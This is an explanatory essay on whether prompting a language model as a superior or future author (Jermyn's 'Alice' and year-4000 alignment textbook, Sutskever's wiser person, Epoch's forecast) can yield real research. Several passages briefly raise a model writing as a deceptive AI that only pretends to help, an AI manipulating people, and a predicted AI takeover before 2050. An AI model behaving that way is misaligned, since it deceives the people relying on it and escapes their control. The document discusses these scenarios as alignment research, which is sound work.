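# Whether Prompting a Text Predictor as a Better Author Than Any in Its Data Yields Real Research

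## Asking a text predictor for the work of a better author

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Repeating this calculation can produce whole documents, such as letters, computer code and scientific papers. Several researchers have proposed using a language model to obtain research that nobody has done yet. They would give it the opening of a document that does not exist, such as a textbook dated 2050 or an article by a scientist more gifted than any living one, and let it write the rest. Critics reply that a program trained to produce likely text will produce a plausible imitation of such a document, or will continue the opening as fiction. The disagreement is about what a model learns in training and how much of that a well-chosen opening can bring out.

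### Learning to predict the next token

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, list the usual contents as general web pages, which often make up a large part of the mix, along with textbooks, academic papers, code and machine-made text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty for that passage.

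The average of this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If one word follows a certain phrase in 70% of documents and another word follows it in 30%, the best prediction gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. A model that put all its probability on the more common word would have a higher average penalty. The penalty therefore measures how well the model predicts what people write, not whether what they write is true.

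Prediction can still require competence. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it well, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication. But Chan and colleagues point out that a good textbook may print a wrong answer in order to explain the error. A model trained on such books may therefore predict the text perfectly well by completing "Answer:" with a wrong option and a helpful account of why it is wrong. They found passages of this sort in a public training collection, including one that demonstrates a common mistake about supply and demand. Even with carefully selected training text, then, predicting what comes next is different from trying to be right.

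To generate text, a small routine picks a token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The user can adjust the routine's "temperature". At a low temperature it almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often.

### What a prompt does

The prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Prompting amounts to conditioning in the sense used in probability theory. The user fixes some of the text, such as a title, a date or an author's name, and the model computes what would probably follow.

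Princeton lecture slides reproduce an example from TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The question to OpenAI's GPT-3 was which great investments carry no risk at all. After a prompt in the style of a conspiracy theory, the model recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies, all of which carry risk. When the same question followed a prompt in the style of a blog post, the model recommended buying a house, which is also risky.

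A text predictor returns the probable continuation of a prompt, which need not be the best one. Jozdien's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) illustrates this with a request for a great many paperclips. A text predictor will write about somebody who buys a lot of paperclips at a shop, because that is how such a text would most likely continue. Likewise, a prompt that asks for great research, such as a proof, gets what usually follows such a request in writing.

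The pseudonymous writer janus drew a general view from observations like these in the 2022 essay "Simulators". On that view, a text predictor is closer to a set of physical laws for text than to an agent with its own goals or an oracle that answers as well as it can. Any scene the prompt describes will unfold under these laws, and any aims, expertise and blind spots belong to the characters in the scene. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells a story from the essay about a user who asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer and got a smart one. The explanation offered is that the first text was only about the question, while the second was one in which somebody clever answers it. This is thin evidence, since one anecdote doesn't show how often the trick fails, but it does show why anyone would expect a better imagined author to yield better work.

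Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) state the view more exactly in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare the training data to the output of a camera. The world produces documents, people and programs collect some of them, and the model learns to predict what the collection will contain. To predict well, the model needs some internal estimate of things the text does not state, such as who wrote it, when, and for whom. Given a prompt, the model in effect infers the circumstances most likely to have produced those words, then predicts what would come next in those circumstances. They consider this a plausible description of current models, but they also list alternatives, including that a model is a loose collection of rules of thumb.

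A user can condition a text predictor only on what could appear in a document, not directly on the facts behind it. A prompt can include the words "experts have confirmed this proof", but the user can't condition on the proof being correct. The output is a prediction of what follows such words in the documents where they occur, some of which are honest, some mistaken and some invented.

### Base models and post-trained models

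The term "text predictor" best fits a base model, which has gone through only pre-training. The chatbots most people know have also gone through post-training. According to Chan and colleagues, developers in post-training usually train the model first on pairs of instructions and good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people preferred one. Many also use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, such as for a correct answer.

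A wrong answer is harder to interpret from a base model than from a post-trained one. In the instruction data, a successful response always follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a good answer has become the likely continuation for a post-trained model. A base model has had no such signal, so its output alone doesn't show whether a wrong answer was its best attempt or a faithful prediction of a document containing that answer.

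Marks and colleagues, writing for the AI company Anthropic, argue that the older picture largely survives post-training. In their account, the model still predicts what a character would say, and post-training makes that character a helpful, knowledgeable "Assistant". They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a user who tells a chatbot to write as a genius is asking it to replace a character that developers have already worked hard to make competent, so the user may gain less than they would with a base model.

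The two kinds are also not perfectly separate. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively pure base model because nobody can rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on the output of other language models. A recent base model may therefore have learned to predict both chatbot and human text.

### A prompt for a superior author, and what can come back

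A superior-author prompt presents the text to be written as the work of someone better, or later, than any author in the training data. Several such proposals appeared in 2022, including a short one in Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models*. That prompt begins "I am Alice, the world's best alignment researcher" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and sets up an interview in which Alice answers a colleague's questions to the best of her ability. The model then writes Alice's answers.

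Those answers could be real research, with claims that are new and true. They could also be imitations that have the headings, confident tone and citations of research but make claims that are false, empty or copied. Jermyn describes one possible source of these, a "Confused Alice" who sincerely but overconfidently believes that she is the best in her field. Such people write too, and an interview with one of them begins with the same words. The answers could also be fiction, because implausible openings are common in stories, jokes and games, and a model may continue the text in one of those genres. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would work equally well as a serious prompt or as the title of an April Fools' post.

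When the answers are poor, the model may lack the ability to do the research, or it may have a latent ability that the prompt failed to bring out. In the second case, another prompt or method might succeed. Elicitation is researchers' term for any method of getting a model to show a latent ability.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the difference with a character in a novel who states that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. Writing a better character would fix the error in the first case, since the novelist has the knowledge to do so, but not in the second.

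Prompting a text predictor as a superior author changes the character it predicts, which can help only if the model already has the knowledge. Jermyn assumed that it did, stipulating in a thought experiment that the model can write a paper containing true and novel mathematics. Conversely, Hubinger and colleagues note that a model might be able to do a task at a superhuman level and still not show it, if the prompt leads it to predict people working today, none of whom could plausibly do the task.

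### An invented example: 1,000 proofs

Some arithmetic shows how far a prompt can go on its own. The numbers here are invented. Imagine 1,000 documents, each with a heading that announces a proof of the same famous open problem. In 900 of them the author has made a mistake, 98 are fiction, and 2 contain a right proof. (No real collection could hold a right proof of a problem that is still open, so the figures are best taken as a predictor's expectations about documents of this type.)

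A perfect predictor assigns probabilities that match these shares exactly. Given only the heading, it continues with a correct proof 2 times in 1,000, because most documents with such a heading are wrong. Sampling at a low temperature would make things worse, since it would favour the most common sort of continuation, which is a mistaken proof.

Now the user adds glowing endorsements from well-known mathematicians to the prompt. Suppose that such endorsements accompany 50% of the right proofs, 1% of the mistaken ones and 20% of the fiction, where praise costs the author nothing. On average that leaves 1 right document, 9 mistaken ones and 19.6 pieces of fiction, or 29.6 in all. The share of right proofs is then

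(0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.01 × 900 + 0.2 × 98) = 1 / 29.6 ≈ 3.4%.

A correct proof is now about seventeen times as likely as before, but the chance of fiction has risen from 9.8% to about 66%, making it the most likely result. The endorsements were 50 times as common among correct proofs as among mistaken ones, but only 2.5 times as common among correct proofs as among stories, so selecting for them removed 99% of the errors but only 80% of the stories.

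Hubinger and colleagues expect further observations, such as a recorded date and web address for each document, to solve the fiction problem in the long run. Suppose that in the invented collection, a respected journal's web address accompanies half of the endorsed correct proofs, half of the endorsed mistaken proofs, and 1% of the endorsed fiction.

| What the prompt contains | Right proof | Mistaken proof | Fiction |
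|---|---|---|---|
| Heading alone | 0.2% | 90% | 9.8% |
| Heading and endorsements | 3.4% | 30.4% | 66.2% |
| Heading, endorsements and journal address | 9.6% | 86.6% | 3.8% |

The stories nearly vanish, but honest errors become the most likely result again, because a journal's address is the same whether the proof it prints is right or wrong. Each clue helps only against kinds of text that seldom contain it. The modest gain is still useful to someone who can check proofs reliably, because finding one right proof in about 30 drafts takes far less work than finding one in 500. In fields where checking is slow or uncertain, a 3.4% success rate is of little use.

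Real models fall short of the perfect predictor. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models' outputs follow a target set of probabilities, using base and instruction-tuned models from three families (Llama, Mistral and Qwen). It measures error by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The tuned models had higher error than the base models in all three families, by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 on average, but the base models were also unreliable, and each failed both targets with five options. The models were small and the targets artificial, and the result does not carry over directly to writing proofs, but it gives reason to doubt that a real model would produce its rare right documents as often as it should.

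A more serious limit is the model's ability to find the proof. The 3.4% is the chance that the predictor continues with a document of the right kind, and the example assumed that it could then write one. A real model still has to work out the proof step by step, and a heading with endorsements contains none of the steps. If the model completed a correct proof in one of every hundred attempts at such a document, the overall chance would fall from 3.4% to 0.034%. If it could never complete one, the chance would be zero, however good the prompt. The text would still read like a correct and celebrated proof, because the model can predict the style even when it cannot find the proof.

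## Sutskever's claim that a predictor can extrapolate to a wiser person

Whether a model could complete a proof that no author in its data could find depends on how far learning to predict those authors can take it beyond them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued to Dwarkesh Patel that it could go some distance beyond them. The interview was released on 27 March 2023 as the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*.

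### The argument in the interview

Patel suggested that predicting the next token might only help a model match human performance, not surpass it. Sutskever granted that it looks that way on the surface, since a program that learns to predict what people do seems able only to copy them. But if the network is "smart enough", he said, a user can ask it, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" He said that such a person might not exist, but he saw "a pretty good chance" that the network could extrapolate how one would behave. When Patel asked where it would get such insight, Sutskever answered, "From the data of regular people."

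Sutskever argued that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For human text, that reality includes people's thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things, and he thought a model could deduce all of these by learning to predict. The model should then be able to guess what someone with an unfamiliar set of characteristics would do, even someone with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us". He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

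The argument comes to this:

1. To predict text very well, a model must learn what produces it.
2. Human text comes from people's thoughts, ideas and habits, so the model learns how these lead to what people write and do.
3. A model that has learned this can work out what a person would do who has a combination of characteristics that nobody has, including much greater ability.
4. A user can ask the model for that person's behaviour.
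5. Therefore a next-token predictor can surpass human performance, up to some limit.

The claim depends mostly on the move from real people to an abler, imaginary one. If a model can predict one author who knows statistics, another who knows chemistry, and a third who checks every line, it might well predict somebody who combines their strengths. Having ideas that nobody has had looks harder. A model may predict with confidence that a better mathematician would solve a certain open problem, but, as with the proofs in the invented example, it still has to find the solution itself. The imaginary person can therefore be no better at mathematics than the model's own computation allows. So the condition that the network be "smart enough" assumes a good part of what Patel was asking about.

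Later in the interview, Sutskever told Patel that a descendant of ChatGPT would at some point suggest fruitful research ideas, but said he did not think this would let people solve problems they couldn't solve before.

### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Twelve days after the interview, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more detailed reason to think that learning from human text need not stop at the human level. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he asked readers to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether the difficulty of that task tops out at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

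Yudkowsky argued that a predictor may need more intelligence than the person whose text it is predicting. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever writes the list can pick 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403. The predictor gets 10,403 first and has to find the factors, which is harder. For primes with hundreds of digits, no one knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky did not expect GPT to manage it.

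The results section of a scientific paper works the same way. Suppose it begins by stating whether a drug lowered blood pressure. The researchers learned this by running a trial, but the predictor has to infer it from the description of the trial. A model with no basis for a prediction would give each outcome 50%. A model with enough knowledge of physiology to give the true outcome 90% would cut the penalty on the word that states the result from 0.69 to about 0.11. Training thus favours knowledge that the researchers lacked until they had their data.

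AGI Friday's mid-2026 newsletter post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* applies this to a new disease, in an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand the disease write down what happens to their patients. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. To predict "fever" reliably, along with the outcomes of thousands of other cases, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, though no doctor ever wrote one down. The example is hypothetical, and the newsletter's author claims only that nothing in the training task sets a clear ceiling, not that current models are smarter than people.

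Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disputed how much Yudkowsky had shown. He had called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. One critic replied that we can learn little from the lowest theoretically possible penalty about the penalty a particular system can reach. Another reader defended a narrower claim, which Yudkowsky confirmed was his: the task leaves room to improve beyond human performance, as almost any task does, such as chess or computing the digits of pi. That claim is hard to deny, but it concerns only what training rewards, and a model may never learn to factor large numbers even if training would reward it for doing so.

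Yudkowsky himself pointed to one obstacle. People may spend hours or days on a text, but a model has to predict each of its tokens in one pass through its layers, which he estimated at perhaps 200 sequential steps for GPT-4. Sutskever similarly told Patel that models were bad at reasoning in several steps when they had to do it "mentally" but quite good when they could think out loud.

### A skilled predictor reproduces mistakes

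Even if training gives a model more skill than the people who wrote its training data, that skill may remain latent. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who plays someone she knows very well. If she can tell which errors the person would make, she will make them on stage, but this doesn't mean that she is equally prone to error.

Suppose a student believes that (a + b)² equals a² + b², and her homework already contains several answers based on this rule. The next question asks for (3 + 4)², which is 49, but she will probably write 25. If students with such a record write 25 in 95% of cases, the best possible prediction gives 25 a probability of 95%. A weaker model that didn't capture her rule might put more probability on 49, so here better prediction makes the output worse as mathematics.

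A model's extra knowledge would appear when it continues the doctors' notes, but not when it continues their explanations of the disease. If a user gives the model the notes of a new patient, it can continue with the right symptoms, because the notes record what happened, whether or not the doctor understood it. If the user gives it the opening of an article in which one of those doctors explains the disease, the most likely continuation is what such a doctor would have written, including the confusion. This is so even though the model would need the same theory of the disease in both cases.

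A user who describes an experiment and adds the heading "Results" is in effect asking for the model's own estimate of how it would turn out, so the prompt doesn't need to invoke a wiser author. Strictly, the model estimates what a published paper would report, which can differ because journals favour some results over others. Hypotheses, proofs and explanations are different because somebody has to think of them, so to predict them the model also has to predict the author's ability. Sutskever's wiser person is meant to remove the limit set by that ability, as are the proposals to condition on a textbook from the future.

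Yudkowsky's argument gives this last step little support because it concerns texts that exist. Training corrects a model that mispredicts a results section. But the training data contains nothing written by a person far wiser than anyone alive, so training never corrects the model's idea of what such a person would write. The model might extrapolate soundly from able people to abler ones, or it might draw on the geniuses in novels. Sutskever offered no experiment in the interview to distinguish between these possibilities. Chess models trained only on weak players' games provide a measured test of such extrapolation, though in chess the rules determine who has won.

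### Epoch's forecast and the typical paper

The question matters to AI forecasts because prediction error is one of the few things about language models that researchers can extrapolate with a formula. If a predictor can only equal the people who wrote its training data, forecasters can extrapolate its error to estimate roughly when computers could do the work of typical scientists. If it can exceed them, the same model might do better work when someone prompts it in the right way. The best-known such forecast, the "Direct Approach" of the research organisation Epoch, needs only the assumption that a predictor can equal them.

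In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) try to find an upper limit on the computation needed to train transformative AI, which Epoch AI defines as AI that would, if widely deployed, bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution. (Autoregressive models write token by token.) They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if an expert judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good as those scientists at whatever the papers require. A model's *k*-performance is their term for the number of tokens the judge has to read before reliably telling the two apart, and a model passes the test for papers if its *k*-performance exceeds the length of a paper.

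The method rests on a link between this number and the training penalty. The average penalty splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p stands for the real frequencies in human text and q for the model's probabilities. H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and D is the excess that comes from the model's errors. D is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a human or the model wrote the text. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76/D tokens on average. Human judges are slower, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a "slowdown" factor *s*:

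k ≈ 1.76 × s / D

Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens, and its median guess for the slowdown is 53. If we round that to 50, the model's excess penalty would have to fall to 1.76 × 50 / 5,600, or about 0.016 per token. Barnett and Besiroglu convert this into computation with a scaling law, a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to show how the penalty falls as the model and its training data grow. With the constants Epoch AI lists, an excess of 0.016 requires roughly 10³¹ arithmetic operations, about a million times as many as the largest training run of the time used.

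Repeating the calculation for an ideal judge, with a slowdown of 1, gives about 10⁴². The forecast therefore depends heavily on how easily the judge is fooled. Epoch AI took its values for the slowdown from an internal poll and calls it perhaps the most subjective parameter. A slower judge makes the target easier to reach, but fooling a slow judge is weaker evidence that a text's author was competent. A judge who only reads has no good way to tell an invented measurement from a real one. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, at least in the definition.

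Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but noted that the scaling laws have many degrees of freedom. He wrote that passing the test would establish the ability to do research "as good as that of the talented human scientist". A model that matched the human papers perfectly would write weak papers as often as people do, and one that wrote far better papers would fail because their quality would distinguish them from the human ones. Barnett and Besiroglu accept this, giving the example of a program that plays Go very well and quite unlike a human. They therefore present their figure as an upper limit, since developers may reach human performance without copying people.

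Epoch AI later built an interactive forecast that combined the limit with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. By March 2024 its default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029, with the middle 80% of outcomes running from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI cautioned that these results were not its authors' all-things-considered views. In an April 2025 interview, Besiroglu himself and his colleague Ege Erdil both had "2045+ timelines", according to the episode description in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025).

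The extrapolation also assumes that developers keep enlarging pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that companies no longer saw sufficient returns from doing so, and the disappointment that met OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its subtitle nevertheless says that the race to scale up pre-training isn't over. Slower growth would mean a model reaches Epoch's threshold later, but would not change the threshold.

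### Sutskever in 2025

Sutskever, by then running his own company, SSI, was more doubtful about pre-training when he spoke to Patel again in late 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*. He still described the training data much as he had in 2023, as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he said the data is finite, and he didn't believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

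His main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but has a worse career than a student who did well after only 100 hours. He also described asking a model to fix a bug and seeing it introduce a second one, then bring back the first when he pointed out the second.

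He did not return to the imaginary wiser person, and these remarks don't retract his claim. Most of them concern reliability and how slowly models learn new skills, rather than what a base model could write in the character of someone else. But predicting what a person unlike anyone in the data would do requires difficult generalisation. If models generalise as poorly as he now says, extrapolating from regular people to a much wiser one is less likely to succeed than he suggested in 2023. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human, and could become superhuman as a result, is 5 to 20 years away, and said that nobody yet knows how to build it.

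## The alignment textbook from the future

Sutskever argued that a good enough predictor could extrapolate to someone more capable than anyone in its data. In 2022, the year before Sutskever's interview, Adam Jermyn assumed such a predictor and worked out what its users should ask it to write. His post *Conditioning Generative Models* starts with the short interview with "Alice" and builds up to a request for an alignment textbook from the year 4000. He added each detail of the longer prompts to rule out a particular way the answer could go wrong, so they show how much a user can control by choosing how a text begins.

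### The model Jermyn assumed

Jermyn's model takes the beginning of a text, as any language model does, and a set of observations about the world, which don't have to be text. In a comment he gave some examples: newspapers report that a laboratory has solved the alignment problem, or a camera ten kilometres above New York would take a picture consistent with people walking in the street. He ruled out the plain statement that a laboratory has solved the problem, because he couldn't see how to turn it into something observable.

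He also assumed that the model stays accurate whatever observations the user gives it, and that it can predict text that real processes could produce as well as text that exists. For example, it could report the result of a chemistry experiment that nobody has run. He thus assumed the ability that Patel asked Sutskever about, which leaves only the question of how to elicit it.

Text-only language models lack the second input, so users have to type the observations into the prompt as further claims by an unknown author.

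### Alice's credentials

Jermyn imagines giving the Alice from the basic prompt a benchmark of alignment research tasks, on which she does well. She could still be "Confused Alice", who happened to succeed on these particular tasks.

His first remedy is to list, under the observations, 132 theorems that Alice has proved, with the proofs in full. Someone who merely overrates herself is unlikely to have proved them, so the model should predict a person with real mathematical skill. This makes her a better alignment researcher only to the extent that mathematical skill and skill at alignment research are correlated. The remedy also limits how good she can be, because the user can only supply proofs that people have already found, and these can't show that Alice is much better than the best of those people.

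Jermyn's second remedy removes this limit. The observations now include Alice's claim to have solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment. She has written each solution both for human readers and for proof checkers, which are programs that verify every step of a formal proof. Three checkers and seven well-regarded researchers have confirmed the solutions. The user only has to name the problems and doesn't need to know how to solve them.

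The user is then relying on a report of a check made in an imagined world, where something might have corrupted the checkers. Jermyn therefore proposes opening the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them independently. He offers this as a guard against manipulation, but it would also expose a model that lacks the mathematical ability he assumed, because a sound checker would reject pages that only look like a proof. If the proofs passed, the user would have solutions to open problems, whatever the truth about Alice. No comparable checker exists for most of what alignment researchers write, such as arguments about how future AI systems will behave. For that work, the user must again hope that someone good at proofs is also good at the rest.

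### Two thousand years of research

Much of the post deals with the separate worry that the model might write as an AI that only pretends to help. Jermyn's other approach, "Patient Research", replaces the gifted individual with a civilisation that has plenty of time.

The observations describe a history that departs from the real one in 2000. Humanity bans research that would make machine learning more capable. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, and regulators scrutinise software before computers will run it. Humanity also spends 2% of its GDP on the alignment problem. These arrangements last for 2,000 years, and although some people break the ban, nobody builds a system with human-level abilities. In 4000, researchers claim to have solved the problem and produce a textbook with proofs that its methods work. Over the next 100 years, engineers build proof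 checkers under strict supervision and use them to verify the book. Independent researchers also read it and confirm, as best they can, that it is correct. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:", and the model is to write the book.

The ban makes it more likely that people wrote the book, and the money and the two millennia make it more likely that they found an answer. The century of checking makes it less likely that the answer is wrong. A user who adds endorsements to the heading of a proof does the same thing on a small scale. Jermyn's setup has one advantage, because its observations describe the world itself, so the model can't explain them as part of a story.

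Jermyn accepts that the scenario is improbable. He thinks this is because nobody knows how to describe a probable future in any detail, not because a solution to alignment is improbable.

A model can meet a condition in a way the user didn't intend if that way is likelier than the intended one. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, by Arun Jose (Jozdien), illustrates this with an example from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction in which people can send things back in time. Someone could arrange matters so that the only consistent future seems to be one where a note arrives with the password to some system. But the note might just read "Do not mess with time", which is also consistent and much simpler. Jermyn saw a similar danger for his textbook. If alignment takes more time or money than the prompt allows, the most likely histories that fit the prompt may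 be ones in which the researchers are confused, or in which somebody did build a powerful AI.

### Solved, or believed to be solved

A reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* asked whether the observations in a prompt describe facts or only what people believe. If a company announces that it has solved alignment, it may have done so, or it may have made a mistake that nobody has noticed. Jermyn cited his examples of newspapers and a camera as observable facts. The reader replied that a newspaper report is an observation about beliefs, so it is consistent with either case, and the two ended in full agreement on this.

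The objection is that even if the model could write the correct book, the prompt might elicit one by people who are sincere but wrong. The hundred years of checking make that less likely, but the user has only a description of the checking, and the readers may all miss the same error, whether there are seven of them or seven hundred.

To catch errors of this kind, Jermyn suggested sampling several textbooks from slightly different scenarios, with other timelines, budgets and restrictions, and comparing them. The user would also run the proofs through checkers built in the real world. Jermyn thought this would likely catch any obvious failures.

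Comparing the books would catch independent slips better than mistakes that come from gaps in the model's knowledge. If each book independently has a 1 in 5 chance of containing a certain slip, three books would all contain it in only 1 case out of 125, so comparison would usually reveal it if any of them did. But if the model wrongly treats a training method as reliable, every book will contain that mistake, because changing the budget in the story from 2% of GDP to 3% doesn't change what the model knows.

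Machine checking is stronger because it doesn't depend on the model's knowledge, but it shows only that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. The textbook's main theorem would be that a certain method produces a safe AI, and a person would still have to judge whether the formal definition of "safe" matches what people mean by it. Jermyn raised this difficulty elsewhere in the post, noting that an AI given an incomplete list of harms could tolerate the ones left out.

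His main reservation was about his starting assumption that the model is robust to conditioning, which he wrote "does a lot of work here". If the model's predictions become unreliable under strange conditions, or if it can't work through long stretches of time, most of the proposed uses become much less plausible. The post doesn't report testing the prompts on a real model, though researchers tried prompts of this kind on GPT-3.5 in 2023.

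### From two thousand years to five

In a follow-up on 21 July 2022, Jermyn asked what a user could still do with a model that has trouble generalising far from its training data. The model he had in mind learns to predict later observations from earlier ones, such as tomorrow's newspaper from today's.

Jermyn first restricted prompts to conditions on events after the training data ends. If a user instead describes a history in which the industrial revolution never happened, the model may still put aeroplanes into its later years, because it has seen them throughout its training data. The text would then mix two inconsistent histories, with unpredictable consequences for anything written in that world. The restriction excludes the year-4000 prompt, whose ban on machine learning begins in 2000. A developer could train a model on data from before some earlier date and then vary everything after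 it, but Jermyn thought there was probably too little data from before the internet.

Jermyn also wanted to keep the model from predicting itself. Researchers in the near future will probably use language models, so predicting their work partly means predicting the model's own output. A prediction can then help make itself true, much as a trusted forecast of a market crash can cause one. The user could specify that nobody uses such models, but that is so unlikely that the model may infer a hidden cause, such as an AI manipulating everyone. He saw two ways around the problem but found neither fully satisfactory.

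Under these restrictions, the user can still make a much more modest request than the textbook. The user asks for the contents of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, as it will be in five years. This requires no special claims about the world. Jermyn suggested specifying that researchers spent more of the five years on the questions that seem most important, or asking what those researchers wish they had worked on instead. The user can also sample many versions of the five years and combine the information from all of them.

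This would work best if alignment splits into many parts that people can work on in parallel. If it needs one long chain of ideas, five years may not be enough, and a longer span raises the chance that the text comes from a deceptive AI. Asking for several spans in turn doesn't help, because to get years six to ten, the user would have to tell the model that five years of research had suddenly appeared today, and Jermyn thought a powerful AI would be almost the only explanation for that. He suggested gaining a few more years with mild conditions, such as an American ban on exporting machine-learning chip designs, which would delay the chips' manufacture.

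The restricted proposal also largely gives up the idea of a superior author. The researchers on the forum five years from now would mostly be the ones who post there today, with five more years of work behind them. An accurate prediction would give users that work early, which would be valuable, but it wouldn't give them the work of researchers wiser than they are.

### What someone in 2050 would write

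John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, raised a more basic objection in *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers* (2022). He called the idea the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", since a model that copied alignment researchers would do no worse than they would, and might be faster. He distinguished, though, between simulating researchers and predicting what they will publish. The ideal simulation would be a copy of a researcher's mind, which could work for a long time in a calm and safe environment. But people usually mean prompting a language model for, say, a johnswentworth post from 2050.

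To write that post, the model would have to extrapolate far beyond the writing it learned from, unless, as he joked, he becomes one of those old researchers who repeat themselves for decades. It could also extrapolate too far. If an AI is going to take over the world before 2050, a very good predictor will predict this and write what that AI would publish under his name. The model would have to avoid both extremes, and he did not know whether the range between them is wide enough to be useful.

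Prompting with a later date or a description of a safer world doesn't fix this. In his account, a prompt only selects among texts that are already possible under the model. Asking what researchers would have written if the world had been different requires altering the model's internal workings to change how it represents the world. By 2022 researchers had done this with decent results in simple cases, but he didn't trust the technique for anything as complicated as a world in which alignment researchers work in peace and succeed.

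A reader replied that fiction gives a model plenty of other worlds to learn from. The reader suggested asking for a post by someone who has spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment, instead of a post from 2050. Someone defending the original argument answered that people in this world wrote all of that fiction. A story set in 2050 contains what its author could imagine at the time of writing, whereas the user wants what a person in 2050 would write. For example, a novel can describe a character winning a prize for curing cancer, but it won't contain the cure, because the novelist doesn't know it.

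The reader then distinguished two ways a model could interpret a heading such as "A LessWrong post from a researcher in 2050" (LessWrong is a discussion site on reasoning and AI). The model could treat it as the start of a story and follow the conventions of fiction, or treat it as a real post with a later date and extrapolate from current trends. The reader thought that enough work on the prompt could bring the model close to the second interpretation.

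The defender accepted that a model could extrapolate to later dates, because the data contains LessWrong posts from many different years and a model could learn how they change over time. But all of the data comes from one world, so a model could not learn from variation in the data how people write in a world that is safe from AI, and no ordinary prompt would make such writing the probable continuation. The defender allowed one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe place, but nobody could write that program without first solving the problem by other means.

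Jermyn's own prompt shows the difficulty. That account of the year 4000, followed by "The contents of the textbook are:", really appears in his post, where the next sentence explains that this is a way to get a textbook from the future without the wait. A text predictor that had learned the post well would continue with that sentence. Other texts that claim to come from the future can have the same problem. For example, LessWrong once ran a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future", and people in the present wrote its entries.

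The objection involves both elicitation and ability. If no opening makes the safer world likely, elicitation fails, because a model could know exactly how that world's researchers would think and still never write as one of them. Continuing the trend over dates, which the defender allowed, depends on ability. A model might predict that researchers will have settled a question by 2050 without being able to settle it itself, as with Sutskever's wiser person.

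Jose was more hopeful. He accepted that text may differ systematically from the world it describes, but pointed out that current models already learn from such text and still seem to have the parts they need. He didn't think alignment research was different in kind from solving mathematics problems. He thought inventive prompting could make up for the gap between text and world, though he allowed that it might become more serious in future models. His argument gives some reason to think the model has the knowledge, but it doesn't show which prompts would elicit it.

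### How improbable a world can a user ask for?

johnswentworth also tried to measure how far a prompt can go. He counted improbability in bits, where each bit halves the chance. If a model gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, a user who asks for a future in which it survives is asking for 5 bits. With a chance of one in a million, the figure is about 20 bits. He expected freak events to dominate the futures that fit such a condition, since a nuclear war or an asteroid would also prevent an AI takeover. Hardly any of these futures would contain researchers peacefully working on alignment.

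A commenter answered that improbability does no harm in itself. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, any given 20-day pattern has a chance of about one in a million, the same 20 bits, yet a model can easily write about a world with that weather. The commenter imagined choosing ordinary weather that keeps certain voters at home, so that politicians who regulate AI strictly win election. The commenter admitted that the model might still give some weight to the possibility that an AI was controlling the weather.

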